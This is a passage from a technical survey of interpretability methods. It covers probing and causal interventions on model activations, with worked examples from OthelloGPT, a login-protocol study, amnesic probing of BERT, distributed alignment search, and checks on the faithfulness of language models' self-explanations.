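The linear result is even weaker than it looks. About 53% of the squares were empty, and empty squares are easy to detect because they depend only on whether anyone has played there. A probe that identified every empty square and guessed the colour of the rest at random would be right 53 + 47/2 = 76.5% of the time. The best linear probe was right 79.6% of the time, so it had learned very little about colour.

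Model errors could not explain the linear probe's failure. The network played legal moves 99.99% of the time, which would be very unlikely if it chose them from a board that was wrong on a fifth of its squares. Li and colleagues concluded that the representation was essentially nonlinear. The table supports this, since the probe's hidden layer helped a lot on the trained networks and hardly at all on the random one.

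Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found a simpler answer for the same synthetic network. They labelled each disc "mine" if it belonged to the player about to move and "yours" if it belonged to the opponent. A linear probe reached 99.6% accuracy with these labels, compared with 75.0% for their linear black/white probe and 98.7% for a nonlinear one.

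A little algebra shows why the labels matter so much. For an occupied square, let m be 1 if the disc is "mine" and −1 if it is "yours". Let t be 1 if black is about to move and −1 if white is. With 1 for black and −1 for white, the colour of the disc is

c = m × t

If the activation holds m and t as separate numbers, a probe needs a hidden layer to read c, for the same reason it needs one to read d in the toy network with two input bits.

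The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) cautions that the original nonlinear probes may have computed the board state themselves. That seems partly right. The trained network already represented the pieces as "mine" or "yours", and a probe's hidden layer could do the last step of converting those labels to black and white.

Splitting the data by which player moves next would have exposed the problem. When black moves next, "black" and "mine" are the same label, so a linear probe trained only on those positions should classify the colours accurately. A probe trained only on positions where white moves next should do so too, with the direction reversed. When a probe trained on all the data scores low but separate probes trained on each of two groups score high, the variable that defines the groups is probably part of the encoding.

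### Othello interventions and later work

Both groups changed the activations to see whether the network used the board. Li and colleagues adjusted an activation until their nonlinear probe gave a different colour for one square. They then compared the network's top predictions with the moves that would be legal on the altered board, and counted wrong and missing moves. The network averaged 0.12 errors with the edit and 2.68 without it. On boards that no legal game could reach, the averages were 0.06 with the edit and 2.59 without it.

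Nanda and colleagues only added the probe's direction for "mine" or "yours" to the residual stream, which resulted in 0.10 errors, compared with a baseline of 2.72. Adding the direction for "empty", which removes a disc, resulted in 0.02 errors, compared with a baseline of 2.73.

These edits are strong evidence that the network uses the board, but they can't show which labels are right. The player to move stays the same during an edit, so turning a black disc white also turns "mine" into "yours" or the reverse. Nanda and colleagues found evidence that favours the relative labels: some attention heads attend only to the current player's moves, and others only to the opponent's.

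Garg later compared the old linear score with a text-only baseline, a classifier that knew which player had placed each disc, and when, but never simulated a flip. The baseline got 80% of squares right and Garg's linear black/white probe got 74%, so the probe gave no evidence that the network tracks flips. The linear "mine"/"theirs" probe got 99%, against a baseline of 81%. The nonlinear black/white probe reached only 89%, compared with 98% in the earlier studies. Garg trained it on about 4,700 positions per square, fewer than in the original work, and attributes the lower accuracy to that. The linear "mine"/"theirs" probe needed no more data than this to reach 99%.

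The linear result has held up in other networks. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) cites work that found it even in a transformer with one layer and one attention head. *MetaOthello* (2026) trained networks on variants of the game and found that linear probes could read the relative board in each, though less accurately in early layers and in networks trained on more than one variant. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) examined the question in several other language models.

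One disagreement is still unexplained. If the network works out the board first and then the legal moves, the correct board should appear at an earlier layer than the correct moves. From about the middle of the game onwards, Nanda and colleagues often found the correct moves at the earlier layer, and the probes also became less accurate towards the end of the game. The effect remained when they looked only at the squares that make a move legal. Yet editing the board late in the game still worked, with 0.11 errors against 1.99. They suggest that the network has several circuits, including a simpler one for nearly full boards. If so, the original explanation is incomplete for late positions, although the same probes supported it for early ones.

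Being able to decode the board from a network also doesn't guarantee that the network treats the same board consistently. Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026), in *From States to Dynamics*, cite a finding by Vafa and colleagues that the championship network may accept a move after one opening and reject it after another that leads to the same board. Cao and colleagues take this to mean that near-perfect decoding can coexist with memorised statistics. But even nonlinear probes had an error of at least 9.4% on the championship network, so the probe scores were already some reason to suspect a problem.

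### A login protocol and a missing count

Relabelling solved the Othello case because the network held the variable in another form. An informal study that appeared on a forum in 2026 reports a variable that its authors believe the model doesn't hold at all. They wrote about 4,000 artificial sessions with a login system and ran them through Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small language model. Reading is always allowed in these sessions, but writing requires a login. Three failed attempts lock the account permanently, and logging out resets the count. A session is always in one of six states:

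- logged in;
- logged out with zero failures;
- logged out with one failure;
- logged out with two failures;
- locked;
- rule broken, which is permanent.

The state never appears by name in the transcripts. The third failed attempt produces the same error message as the first two, so the only way to tell "two failures" from "locked" is to count the failed attempts.

A linear probe, trained and tested on separate sessions, predicted the state from the activation at each event. It was right 88.6% of the time, compared with 76.9% for a classifier that used only the text and 20% for always guessing the most common state. Some groups of events can lead to different final states depending on their order. For example, a login and a logout can leave the user logged in or logged out. Where order matters in this way, no method that ignores it can exceed 60.4% accuracy, but the probe reached 80.8%.

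This is good evidence that the activations reflect the order of events. It is weaker evidence that the model tracks the whole protocol, because the model could resolve many of these cases by remembering only whether the last login came before or after the last logout. A text baseline that also used the order of recent events would measure how much this rule explains.

The authors also tested probes on an untrained network and on a control task. Probes on the untrained network scored much lower, but the control task suggested that probes on early layers had partly memorised the templates. The authors therefore used layer 18, although accuracy was highest at layer 4.

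The probe was right about 96% of the time for states such as "zero failures" and "logged in", but only 70% of the time for "two failures", which it mostly confused with "locked". At positions where order matters, its accuracy in choosing between those two states was 50.8%. Accuracy was not meaningfully higher at any layer. In a second set of sessions, which stated the rules at the start, accuracy was 56%.

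The second set is the fairer test, because without the rules the model has no way to learn that the third failure locks the account. It could still count failures, but counting would be less useful. The number of positions tested also affects how much the 50.8% figure rules out. With 200 independent positions, the 95% interval would run from about 44% to 58%, and with 2,000 from about 49% to 53%.

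Immediately after a failed attempt, the probe correctly identified "two failures" 82% of the time and "locked" 59% of the time. After five to eight uneventful turns, it correctly identified "two failures" only 10% of the time, while its accuracy on "locked" rose to as much as 96%. The authors suggest that the model becomes more certain that the account is locked.

The probe itself could cause the same drift. Reading is one of the few things a user with a locked account can do without breaking a rule, so long quiet stretches may be more common in locked sessions. A probe that could detect the time since the last failure, but not the number of failures, would then learn to predict "locked" after a long quiet stretch. Training the probe on equal numbers of locked and unlocked examples at every delay would test this.

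### What split-half agreement can show

When the probe labels a "two failures" state as "locked", either the model represents the wrong state, or it represents no count and the probe's output is a guess. To find out which, the authors trained two new probes on separate halves of the training data and compared their predictions at positions where the original probe had been wrong. The two probes agreed on only 34% of these positions. The authors also checked 29 kinds of confusion between states, and the highest agreement for any one kind was 62%. They concluded that the errors came from the probe and not from a wrong count in the model.

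If the model clearly encodes a wrong state, two separately trained probes should both find it, so low agreement between them is evidence against a stable linear readout of that state. But it doesn't show that the activations contain no count, because two probes also disagree when a real signal is weak and each has too little data to estimate its direction.

The figure of 34% is also too low for simple guessing between two states. Suppose that, at a given position, a probe trained on a random half of the data predicts "locked" with probability p and "two failures" otherwise. Two such probes agree with probability

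p² + (1 − p)²

which is never below 50%. On average, then, pure coin tosses would agree more often than these probes did. Perhaps the new probes spread their guesses over three or more states. Or perhaps this particular split produced one probe that leaned towards "locked" and another that leaned towards "two failures", which can push agreement well below 50%. Repeating the test with 20 random splits would show which.

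Measuring agreement only on the original probe's errors also lowers the 34% figure, because it selects the hardest positions. Suppose every probe is always right on 80% of positions and guesses at random between two answers on the other 20%. Each probe is then 90% accurate, and any two agree on 90% of positions. But the original probe's errors all fall in the hard 20%, where two other probes agree only half the time. The 34% therefore needs a comparison, such as agreement on positions where the original probe was right and as confident as it was on its errors (79% to 93%).

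High agreement would also have been hard to interpret. Two linear probes of the same kind usually converge on the same weights as their training data grow, whatever the model encodes. If the activations contain nothing about a variable, both probes learn to give the most common answer and agree every time. In the Othello network, two linear black/white probes trained on millions of games should make nearly the same mistakes, even though the network represents the board correctly. A shared confound also makes probes agree. If "locked" is more common after long quiet stretches in both halves of the login data, both probes will learn to predict "locked" after one.

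Where the original probe was wrong, the new probes may agree on its wrong answer or on the correct one. Only agreement on the wrong answer suggests that the model holds a wrong state, so a researcher should report the two kinds of agreement separately.

Split-half agreement is therefore most useful for step 3, as a check on whether the probe had enough data. Detecting a model error requires examining the model's behaviour. The login protocol is well suited to this because another login attempt is legal after two failures but breaks a rule once the account is locked. If the model holds the wrong state, its behaviour should fit the probe's reading better than it fits the true state. The authors planned but did not run a test of this kind, in which a task would push the model towards writing.

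### What a negative result supports

The login study concludes that the model does not store the distinction between "two failures" and "locked". Its evidence supports only the narrower claim that linear probes trained on these sessions could not separate the two at the positions they read in one small model. The study included no causal tests and used one protocol, so we cannot yet draw conclusions about larger models or other kinds of counting.

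The study includes a success under the same conditions, which every negative result needs. The same probes correctly identified "logged in" and "zero failures" about 96% of the time, so faulty files or a broken training procedure are unlikely. But those states may have much stronger signals than a count.

Planting a signal gives a better idea of what the probe could have missed. The researcher adds a small multiple of a fixed random vector to the saved activations for one state, subtracts it for the other, and retrains the probe. Repeating this with larger multiples shows how strong a signal must be before the probe detects it. If the signal separates the two states' averages by half a standard deviation along its direction, and the values are normally distributed, even the best probe using that direction alone would be right only about 60% of the time. A score of 56% could therefore come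 from a real signal that is too weak to read reliably.

The model may also hold the count in a form that nobody tried. Three failed attempts leave three error messages in the transcript, and the model can attend to all of them later. While it is only reading the transcript, it doesn't need to add them up at each event. It could count them when a decision depends on the total. Li, Guo and Andreas point out that simulating a system of states and transitions like this one can be reduced to tracking rearranged objects, which their models learned to do. Adding a question such as "Is the account locked?" to the end of each session, and probing at its last token, would test whether Qwen counts on demand.

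## Testing whether the model uses what the probe reads

Because a probe's score can't show whether the model uses a variable, researchers intervene on the activations and check whether the answer changes as the explanation predicts.

### Adding, removing and swapping

A linear probe supplies a direction along which to make the change. Let d be the probe's weight vector divided by its own length, so that d has length 1. The activation's component along d is then h·d. There are three common interventions:

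| Intervention | Formula | New component along d |
|---|---|---|
| Adding | h′ = h + αd | h·d + α |
| Removing | h′ = h − (h·d)d | 0 |
| Swapping | h′ = h + (s·d − h·d)d | s·d, from another input's activation s |

For example, if h = (2, 1) and d = (0.6, 0.8), the component of h along d is 2. Adding 4d to h gives (4.4, 4.2), which has a component of 6. Removing the component from h leaves (0.8, −0.6). If a second input has the activation s = (1, 3), its component is 3, and replacing h's component with it gives (2.6, 1.8). All three operations change h only along d.

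Steering, which adds a multiple αd of the probe's direction d to the activations, gives the weakest evidence. If d has a cosine of only 0.1 with the direction along which the model reads the variable, adding 10d changes the model's reading as much as adding one unit of the correct direction. A probe that mostly reads a correlated property can therefore still steer the model if α is large enough. It helps to compare α with the normal gap along d between activations with different values of the variable.

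Removing a direction tests whether the model needs it, but this sets the component to zero, which may be a meaningful value. In the toy network whose third entry records whether two bits differ, 0 means that the bits match, so removing that entry would make the network answer as if they matched. Setting the component to its average over the data is usually more neutral.

Swapping tests the most specific prediction, because the explanation has to say which new answer should follow.

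A preliminary comparison posted on a forum in 2026 shows that adding a direction and removing it can give different results. Its author trained two probes for sycophancy on a Llama-3 model, one by difference of means and one by logistic regression. Both detected sycophancy well, and steering against either direction reduced it. Removing the difference-of-means direction also reduced it, but removing the logistic-regression direction had no clear effect. This would fit Marks and Tegmark's argument that logistic regression finds a direction tilted away from the one in which a model stores a variable, but it is one unreviewed result on one model.

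### Ruling out general damage

Almost any change to an activation can make a model worse, so a drop in accuracy after removing the probe's direction needs a comparison. The usual comparison is removing a random direction. This test is often too lenient, because a random direction in a space of 4,096 dimensions holds on average only 1/4,096 of an activation's squared length. The probe's direction may hold much more, and removing it could do more damage for that reason alone.

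In *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied models trained on both images and text, and removed the direction between the average text and average image representations. Removing it at one layer of Chameleon-7B lowered accuracy on written navigation problems by 27.6 percentage points and raised accuracy on true/false logic by 5.6 points. As a stricter control, they then compared it, across the first eight layers, with other directions that removed the same amount of the activation. Removing the original direction hurt navigation 15.2 points more than logic. For the matched directions, the difference was −1.9 points.

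Including a task that shouldn't need the variable also helps researchers avoid reading too much into a drop in performance. Two of their models, BAGEL and Janus-Pro, have separate pathways for understanding and generating images. Probes could decode spatial information from the understanding pathway, but removing the corresponding direction harmed performance broadly, so the drop isn't evidence that the models use that direction for spatial reasoning in particular.

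### Scoring a swap

Swapping a variable's value in from another input is also called an interchange intervention. The input that the model is processing is the base, and the input that supplies the new value is the source. The researcher makes the same swap in the explanation and in the model, and compares the two answers:

IIA = (number of pairs with matching answers) / (number of pairs)

*MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), illustrates interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) with addition. In 17 + 25, the ones digits sum to 12, so an explanation based on carrying gives a carry of 1 and an answer of 42. In 30 + 47, the carry is 0. Putting this carry into the first sum changes the explanation's answer to 32. If the model also answers 32 after the corresponding swap in its activations, the pair counts as a match.

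Here are that pair and three others, with invented answers for the model:

| Base | Source | Explanation after swap | Model after swap | Match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 + 25 | 30 + 47 | 32 | 32 | yes |
| 17 + 25 | 18 + 36 | 42 | 42 | yes |
| 21 + 34 | 19 + 45 | 65 | 55 | no |
| 16 + 38 | 20 + 51 | 44 | 44 | yes |

The IIA is 75%. But the second pair has the same carry in both sums, so it would match even if the swap did nothing. The IIA should therefore be compared with a baseline of 25%, which is what an ineffective swap would score on these four pairs.

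A researcher can test a probe's direction this way by swapping only the component along that direction. High IIA is much stronger evidence than decodability because it shows that the model's answer depends on the component in the way the explanation requires.

### Properties a task does not need

Two studies from 2020 showed that a probe's success is weak evidence that the model uses what the probe reads. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another. In one version of the training data, every main verb was in the past tense, so tense could not help with the task. Probes still identified tense in new sentences with 82.8% accuracy, where chance is 50%. Accuracy was 82.9% for the same type of network trained on an equal amount of ordinary data.

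Much of the information about tense came from word vectors trained earlier on other text. When the networks started with random word vectors, accuracy fell to 63.1% with past-tense data and 63.8% with ordinary data. Both figures are still above chance, although neither the task nor the earlier training rewarded the first network for encoding tense.

In a synthetic version, Ravichander and colleagues had networks judge whether two strings began with the same letter, "a" or "b", and inserted a "c" later in half of the strings at random. Probes could detect the "c" well above chance, though less easily in smaller networks. These were recurrent networks, but a transformer's residual stream also has plenty of room for unneeded information.

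Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, tested use directly by removing a property from BERT's activations and measuring how well BERT still predicted words. A single linear probe rarely captures all of the linear information about a property, so they removed it in steps:

1. Train a linear classifier to predict the property.
2. Remove the directions that the classifier uses.
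3. Train a new classifier on what remains.
4. Repeat until a classifier does hardly better than always guessing the most common value.

They made the change at BERT's last layer, just before it predicts a word. Before any removal, BERT's word accuracy was about 94%.

| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions removed | Word accuracy after removal | After random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
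| Part of speech, 45 classes | 89.5% | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Part of speech, 12 classes | 92.3% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Named entity | 93.5% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of phrase | 85.1% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |

Probes identified where phrases start far more accurately than the 59.3% from always guessing the most common value, yet removing this information didn't lower BERT's accuracy at predicting words. Phrase starts are a clear case of a variable that can be decoded but that the next step of the computation doesn't need. However, BERT could see the word it had to predict in this experiment, so the result doesn't show that it never uses phrase boundaries. When Elazar and colleagues hid the word, removing phrase starts lowered accuracy slightly, from 57.7% to 56.9%, with the largest effect in middle layers.

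The result for grammatical relations is much less clear. BERT's activations have 768 entries, so removing 738 directions leaves only 30, and removing random directions was nearly as harmful. Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, repeated the experiment with two methods that remove far fewer directions. Mean projection removes one direction per class, the one that runs from the average activation of the other classes to the average activation of that class. LEACE guarantees that no linear information about the property remains. Each cell gives BERT's word accuracy after targeted removal, followed by its accuracy after removing the same number of random directions.

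| Property | Original method | Mean projection | LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 8.7% / 4.7% | 79.5% / 94.0% | 86.8% / 93.7% |
| Part of speech, 45 classes | 14.6% / 4.9% | 65.4% / 93.9% | 71.0% / 94.0% |
| Part of speech, 12 classes | 73.0% / 90.2% | 86.9% / 94.1% | 90.2% / 94.0% |

With the original method, random removal did more damage than targeted removal for two of the three properties, but with the newer methods targeted removal always did more. So BERT seems to use all three properties, though much less than the first experiment suggested. For the 45 parts of speech, the loss is 23 to 29 points instead of about 80.

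In a second control, Elazar and colleagues gave BERT the correct labels for the removed property and retrained its output layer. If accuracy recovers, the missing property can account for the earlier drop. For the 12 parts of speech, accuracy rose to 97.3%, higher than before the removal. The labels and the retraining evidently helped in other ways too, so a full recovery doesn't prove that the method removed only the intended property.

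### Completeness and selectivity

A good intervention changes the target variable fully and leaves other variables alone. *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (Canby, Davies and colleagues, 2024) calls these criteria completeness and selectivity. This selectivity is unrelated to the one that Hewitt and Liang measure with control tasks. Canby and colleagues score both criteria with validation probes, which they train on different data from the probes that guide the intervention.

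The test case was the choice between "lock" and "locks" in sentences such as "the boy with the keys ___ the door". The target variable is whether the subject, "boy", is singular or plural, and the variable to leave alone is whether the nearby noun, "keys", is singular or plural.

Suppose an intervention tries to make the subject plural, and the validation probe then gives "plural" a probability of 0.9. With P for the probe's distribution after the intervention and P* for the intended one,

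completeness = 1 − δ(P, P*)

where δ is the total variation distance. For a variable with two values, this is just the difference between the two probabilities of one value. Here it is 1 − 0.9 = 0.1, so completeness is 0.9.

For the nearby noun, suppose a second validation probe gave "plural" a probability of 0.8 before the intervention and 0.6 after it. The distance is 0.2. Selectivity divides this by m, the largest distance possible from the original distribution, which is 0.8 here:

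selectivity = 1 − δ(P after, P before) / m = 1 − 0.2 / 0.8 = 0.75

Canby and colleagues combine the two scores with the harmonic mean, which they call reliability:

reliability = 2 × 0.9 × 0.75 / (0.9 + 0.75) ≈ 0.82

An intervention that does nothing has perfect selectivity, but its low completeness keeps its reliability low.

In BERT, no method was reliable at every layer. Methods that set a variable to a new value were far more reliable than methods that removed it. Nonlinear methods did better in early and middle layers, and linear ones in later layers. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) points out that a more powerful intervention may be more complete but also cause more collateral damage. *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs* (2026) later applied the same scores to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, where they can help researchers choose between interventions before looking at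 the model's answers.

Because these scores come from probes, an intervention could score well by exploiting flaws in the probes, as counterfactual embeddings did in the a² − b² network, without changing what the model uses. Training the validation probes on separate data helps only partly, since similar probes may rely on the same quirk. In BERT, though, more reliable methods also changed the model's answers more, so the scores do seem to reflect something that affects the model's behavior.

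### Which parts of a direction matter

A probe's direction can combine features that the model uses with others that it ignores. *Decodability is Not Causality* separates them in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, using a probe for whether a statement is true. The model's instructions were to answer "True" or "False" incorrectly. A sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary, supplied 16,384 features:

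h ≈ Σ fᵢuᵢ

Here fᵢ is how strongly feature i is active, and uᵢ is its direction. The study ranked features by their alignment with the probe's weights and, separately, by their effect on the logits for "True" and "False". The two top-16 lists shared only 2 features, though that is more than the 0.02 expected by chance.

The study then removed groups of features and counted how often the model's answer flipped:

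| Features removed | Answers flipped |
|---|---|
| Shared by both rankings | 13% to 27% |
| High in the probe ranking only | 6% |
| Random | 1% |

The shared groups contained 16 to 54 features, taken from lists longer than the top 16. When the features were chosen on half of the statements and tested on the other half, the gap was smaller, with 12.2% of answers flipped for shared features and 8.5% for probe-only ones. Shared features still had the larger effect, but the first comparison probably overstates the difference.

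Removing the probe's whole direction flipped 18.1% of the answers, so the model does use that direction to some extent, although the paper's title might suggest otherwise. Removing 16 features chosen by both their alignment with the probe and their activity flipped 17.6%, almost three times as many as when the features were chosen by alignment alone. Much of the mismatch therefore came from ignoring how active each feature was. Removing a feature that aligns closely with the probe changes little if the feature is almost always inactive.

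The ranking by effect on the logits was no better by itself, with 5.4% of answers flipped. It measures the effect of a tiny change, which can be a poor guide to the effect of removing a feature completely. The features that a probe weights most can also depend on how it was trained. For a logistic-regression probe on the same data, changing the penalty replaced most of the top 30 features while training accuracy stayed at 98% or higher. A probe's top features are therefore candidates to test by intervention.

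### Distributed alignment search

Instead of starting with a probe, distributed alignment search (DAS) looks for the directions that make swaps work. The search needs an explanation, a set of base and source inputs, and a chosen activation:

1. Start with k random unit vectors at right angles to each other, as the columns of a matrix B.
2. Run the model on both inputs and swap the part of the activation along these directions: h′ = h + BBᵀ(s − h).
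3. Adjust B to make the explanation's predicted answer more likely, leaving the model's weights unchanged.
4. Measure IIA on new pairs.

With k = 1, step 2 is the same swap as before. A probe learns from labels for the variable, whereas DAS learns from the answers the model should give after a swap.

Mueller and colleagues compared DAS with other methods on several tasks. In one, a model reads a sentence such as "A box is brown" and picks the box's colour from four lettered choices. Under their explanation, the model first finds the position of the correct choice and then retrieves its letter. Suppose the base has choices A, B, C and D with the fourth correct, and the source has P, Q, R and S with the second correct. Swapping the position should change the answer to B, while swapping the letter should change it to Q, so the two variables can be told apart.

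The table shows IIA averaged over layers, with the best layer in brackets. The first two columns are for Gemma-2-2B, and the last is for the carry in two-digit addition, tested on Llama-3.1-8B.

| What the swap replaces | Letter | Position | Carry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directions found by DAS | 95% (100%) | 79% (96%) | 52% (66%) |
| Selected entries of the activation | 89% (100%) | 56% (76%) | 52% (64%) |
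| Selected sparse-autoencoder features | 76% (89%) | 48% (57%) | 41% (60%) |
| The whole activation | 62% (100%) | 43% (69%) | 35% (46%) |

DAS had the highest average in most of the benchmark's tests, while sparse-autoencoder features were no better than ordinary entries. The position column gives the clearest support for an explanation, because at its best layer DAS did far better than swapping the whole activation. The 100% scores for the letter are weaker evidence, because the activation at the last position largely determines the answer near the end of the network, so replacing all of it would work under almost any explanation.

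The carry results are weak. The swap should always change the answer in half of the benchmark's pairs and leave it unchanged in about half of the rest, so a swap with no effect would score about 25%. On Gemma-2-2B, DAS averaged 31%, which Mueller and colleagues treat as chance. Perhaps these models don't add by carrying, or perhaps they hold the carry at a position the benchmark didn't test or in a form that linear directions can't isolate.

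### Unnatural activations

An intervention can create an activation that no input would produce. In the toy network, swapping a 1 into the third entry when both bits are 0 gives (0, 0, 1), where the third entry contradicts the first two. The test uses this contradiction to show which entry the output depends on. In a deep network, though, later layers may respond to the contradiction in ways they never respond to real inputs.

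In *Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control*, Bhalla, Srinivas and colleagues (2024) acknowledge that edited activations may fall outside the model's normal range. They argue that adding a vector may still be reasonable, because the model's own blocks also add vectors to the residual stream. In their experiments on language models, interventions often made the text less coherent, and prompting the model for the change worked better.

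Swapping gives a component a value that occurs on real inputs, while adding a steering vector can push it to any value. With either method, a researcher can check that the edited component stays within its normal range and that the model still does well on unrelated tasks.

### Later layers that compensate

Removing a variable may have no effect because the model has another copy or can compute it again. Suppose the output depends on the larger of two identical copies. Removing one copy would not change the output, but removing both would.

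Elazar and colleagues found signs that BERT can recover information after it is removed. When they removed part-of-speech information from any one of the first seven layers, new probes on later layers were only 5.7 to 12.7 points less accurate than usual. The later layers may have rebuilt the information from other words, or from nonlinear traces that the removal missed.

Teplica, Liu and colleagues (2025) note in *SCIURus* that switching off a single component often has little effect on a large language model. Besides switching off components one at a time, they switched off random groups and used regression to estimate each component's contribution. In the example with two copies, this method would attribute some contribution to each copy, because some groups would contain both.

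If removing a variable has no effect, that is weak evidence that the model doesn't use it. The result is easier to interpret if the researcher then trains new probes on later layers. If those probes can still read the variable, the model may be able to as well, and the researcher should also remove it from those layers and from other token positions.

### An illusion in swapped directions

A swap can also succeed for the wrong reason. In 2023, Makelov, Lange and Nanda showed that a direction can control a model's output even though the model doesn't normally use it. Take a network that turns an input x into the activation (x, 0, x) and computes its output as

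y = 2h₂ + h₃

The network uses only the third entry, because the output doesn't depend on the first and the second is always 0. Suppose we swap the component along (1, 1, 0)/√2 from a source with x = 5 into a base with x = 3. The activation changes from (3, 0, 3) to (4, 1, 3), and the output changes from 3 to 2 × 1 + 3 = 5. This matches the source's output, although the third entry hasn't changed.

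The swap works because it takes the difference between the inputs from the first entry and writes part of it into the second, which is normally inactive. DAS could choose this direction because it only requires the swap to produce the right output. A probe would not reveal the problem either, since the component along this direction is x/√2 and a probe could read x from it perfectly.

One check is to split the direction into a part that can affect the output, which here points along the second entry, and a part that can't, which points along the first. Swapping only the second entry changes nothing, because it is 0 for both inputs. The direction's apparent effect therefore depends on the first entry, which doesn't affect the output. Makelov and colleagues also reported such illusions in language models, in tasks that involved recalling facts and identifying a person in a sentence.

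Wu, Geiger and colleagues replied in 2024 that reasonable explanations can fail this check too. Suppose an activation has two entries (a, b), the output is a + b, and b is always −a in the data. The explanation that the first entry holds a is correct. If the base is (3, −3) and the source is (5, −5), swapping in the source's first entry gives (5, −3) and an output of 2, as the explanation predicts. But the output depends only on the sum of the entries, which is 0 for both inputs, so swapping only the part of the direction that affects the sum changes nothing. The correct explanation would therefore fail the check and be labelled an illusion.

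Wu and colleagues also attributed the illusions in language models to the way Makelov and colleagues had trained and tested their directions. The reply shows that failing the check doesn't prove an explanation wrong. The original example still shows that a successful swap and a successful probe, even together, don't prove that the model normally uses a direction. Tracing which earlier components write to the direction and which later ones read from it would give better evidence.

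### Maps that can fit any algorithm

DAS finds only variables that lie along straight directions. One extension passes the activation through a learned nonlinear map, swaps part of the result, and maps it back. In 2025, Sutter and colleagues argued that without limits on the map, this test can support almost any algorithm as an explanation of the network.

The carry example helps show why. If the explanation is right, the model should answer 17 + 25 with 32 after we swap in the carry from 30 + 47. But if every prompt has a different activation, a flexible enough map could turn the swapped result into the activation for 15 + 17. The model would then answer 32 because of the map. Such a map could make many other explanations appear to succeed too.

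Sutter and colleagues proved a general version of this under assumptions they consider reasonable. They also trained nonlinear maps on language models with random weights, using sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to", where the correct continuation is "Mary". The random models couldn't do the task, but IIA still reached 100%.

This is the causal version of the problem of a probe learning the task by itself. Sutter and colleagues conclude that swaps are informative only if we assume something about how networks encode variables. One such assumption is that the encoding is linear. Restricting the map to linear directions excludes many false matches but can miss variables that a network stores nonlinearly. A researcher who uses a more flexible map can run the same search on a network with random weights and for a rival algorithm. If those searches also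 succeed, the original result doesn't support the explanation.

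## Checking explanations written in words

An explanation written as a program gives every intermediate variable a value on every input, but one written in ordinary sentences leaves the reader to work out most of those values. Written explanations now come from language models explaining their own answers, from agents (language models that run experiments with software tools) explaining parts of other models, and from systems that describe individual activations. All of these can produce convincing sentences that are false. Before a probe can check a sentence, someone has to decide what would have to be true inside the model for the sentence to be right.

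### From a sentence to testable claims

A testable claim needs a variable, a location and an expected effect. In an example from Bhan, Vittaut and colleagues (2026), in *NeuroFaith*, a language model has to complete "The country of origin of the movie maker that directed the movie Persona is". Suppose it answers "Sweden" and explains, "Ingmar Bergman directed Persona, and he was Swedish." The question takes two hops, from the film to its director and from the director to his country, so the explanation contains two claims:

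| Claim | Variable | Location | Expected effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model identified the director | the film's director | last token of "Persona", early layers | swapping in Federico Fellini changes the answer to "Italy" |
| It then found his country | the director's country | final token, later layers | swapping in "Italy" changes the answer to "Italy" |

The explanation gives only the variables, so the researcher has to decide where to probe for them. Here the locations come from earlier work, which found that models identify the director in early layers, at the last token of the title. If a probe fails there, the explanation may still be true of another location. Word order also matters, because the activation at the title can depend on "directed" only if that word comes before the title, as it does here.

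Some claims are too vague to probe. "I drew on my knowledge of cinema" doesn't identify anything that would differ between two questions about films, and "I considered the context carefully" would fit any activation. One test is to ask two people to label the same 20 prompts according to the claim. If they can't agree on the labels, a probe has nothing definite to predict. A claim such as "I learned this from film reviews" is specific enough, but it is about the training data, so activations from a single prompt can't confirm or refute it.

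### Testing the two-hop explanation

To test the first claim, a researcher could put the titles of a few hundred films into the same question, with several films by each director, and train a linear probe on the activation at the end of each title. The test set should contain other films by the same directors. Titles rarely reveal who directed a film, so a text-only baseline should do badly.

Even a very accurate probe would not show whether the model retrieved the director's name in order to answer this question, because the model may retrieve it whenever it processes the title. Running the same probe on prompts that ask for the film's year of release would test this. If the probe identifies the director just as accurately on those prompts, its success on the original question is weak evidence about how the model determined the country.

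*Persona* is also a poor test case because it is itself a Swedish film. A model that linked the title directly to Sweden would give the right answer without using the director. *What's Eating Gilbert Grape* is better, since it is an American film by a Swedish director, Lasse Hallström. A model that used the film's country would answer "the United States".

The probe could also be detecting the director's country instead of his identity, so the data should include several directors from each country. A swap can also separate the two variables. Replacing Bergman with Hallström should leave the answer "Sweden" unchanged, but if the question asks for the director's city of birth, the answer should change from Uppsala to Stockholm.

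### How NeuroFaith scores self-explanations

Bhan and colleagues automate part of this process with a method called NeuroFaith. For two-hop questions, a second language model, Qwen3-32B, extracts the intermediate name from the explanation. Another technique, Patchscopes, then inserts activations from the original question into a different prompt, and the model continues that prompt with a description of them. The explanation counts as faithful if the extracted name appears in at least one description.

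The results below are for questions built from Wikidata. The third and fourth columns cover only questions the model answered correctly.

| Model | Correct answers | Explanation names the right bridge | Right bridge found in activations | Faithful, correct answers | Faithful, wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 7.1% | 58.0% | 48.3% | 48.4% | 57.6% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 16.6% | 74.0% | 58.5% | 60.8% | 55.0% |
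| Gemma-2-27B | 22.3% | 77.8% | 64.9% | 68.8% | 60.2% |
| Mistral-7B | 21.2% | 70.2% | 52.9% | 51.1% | 32.6% |

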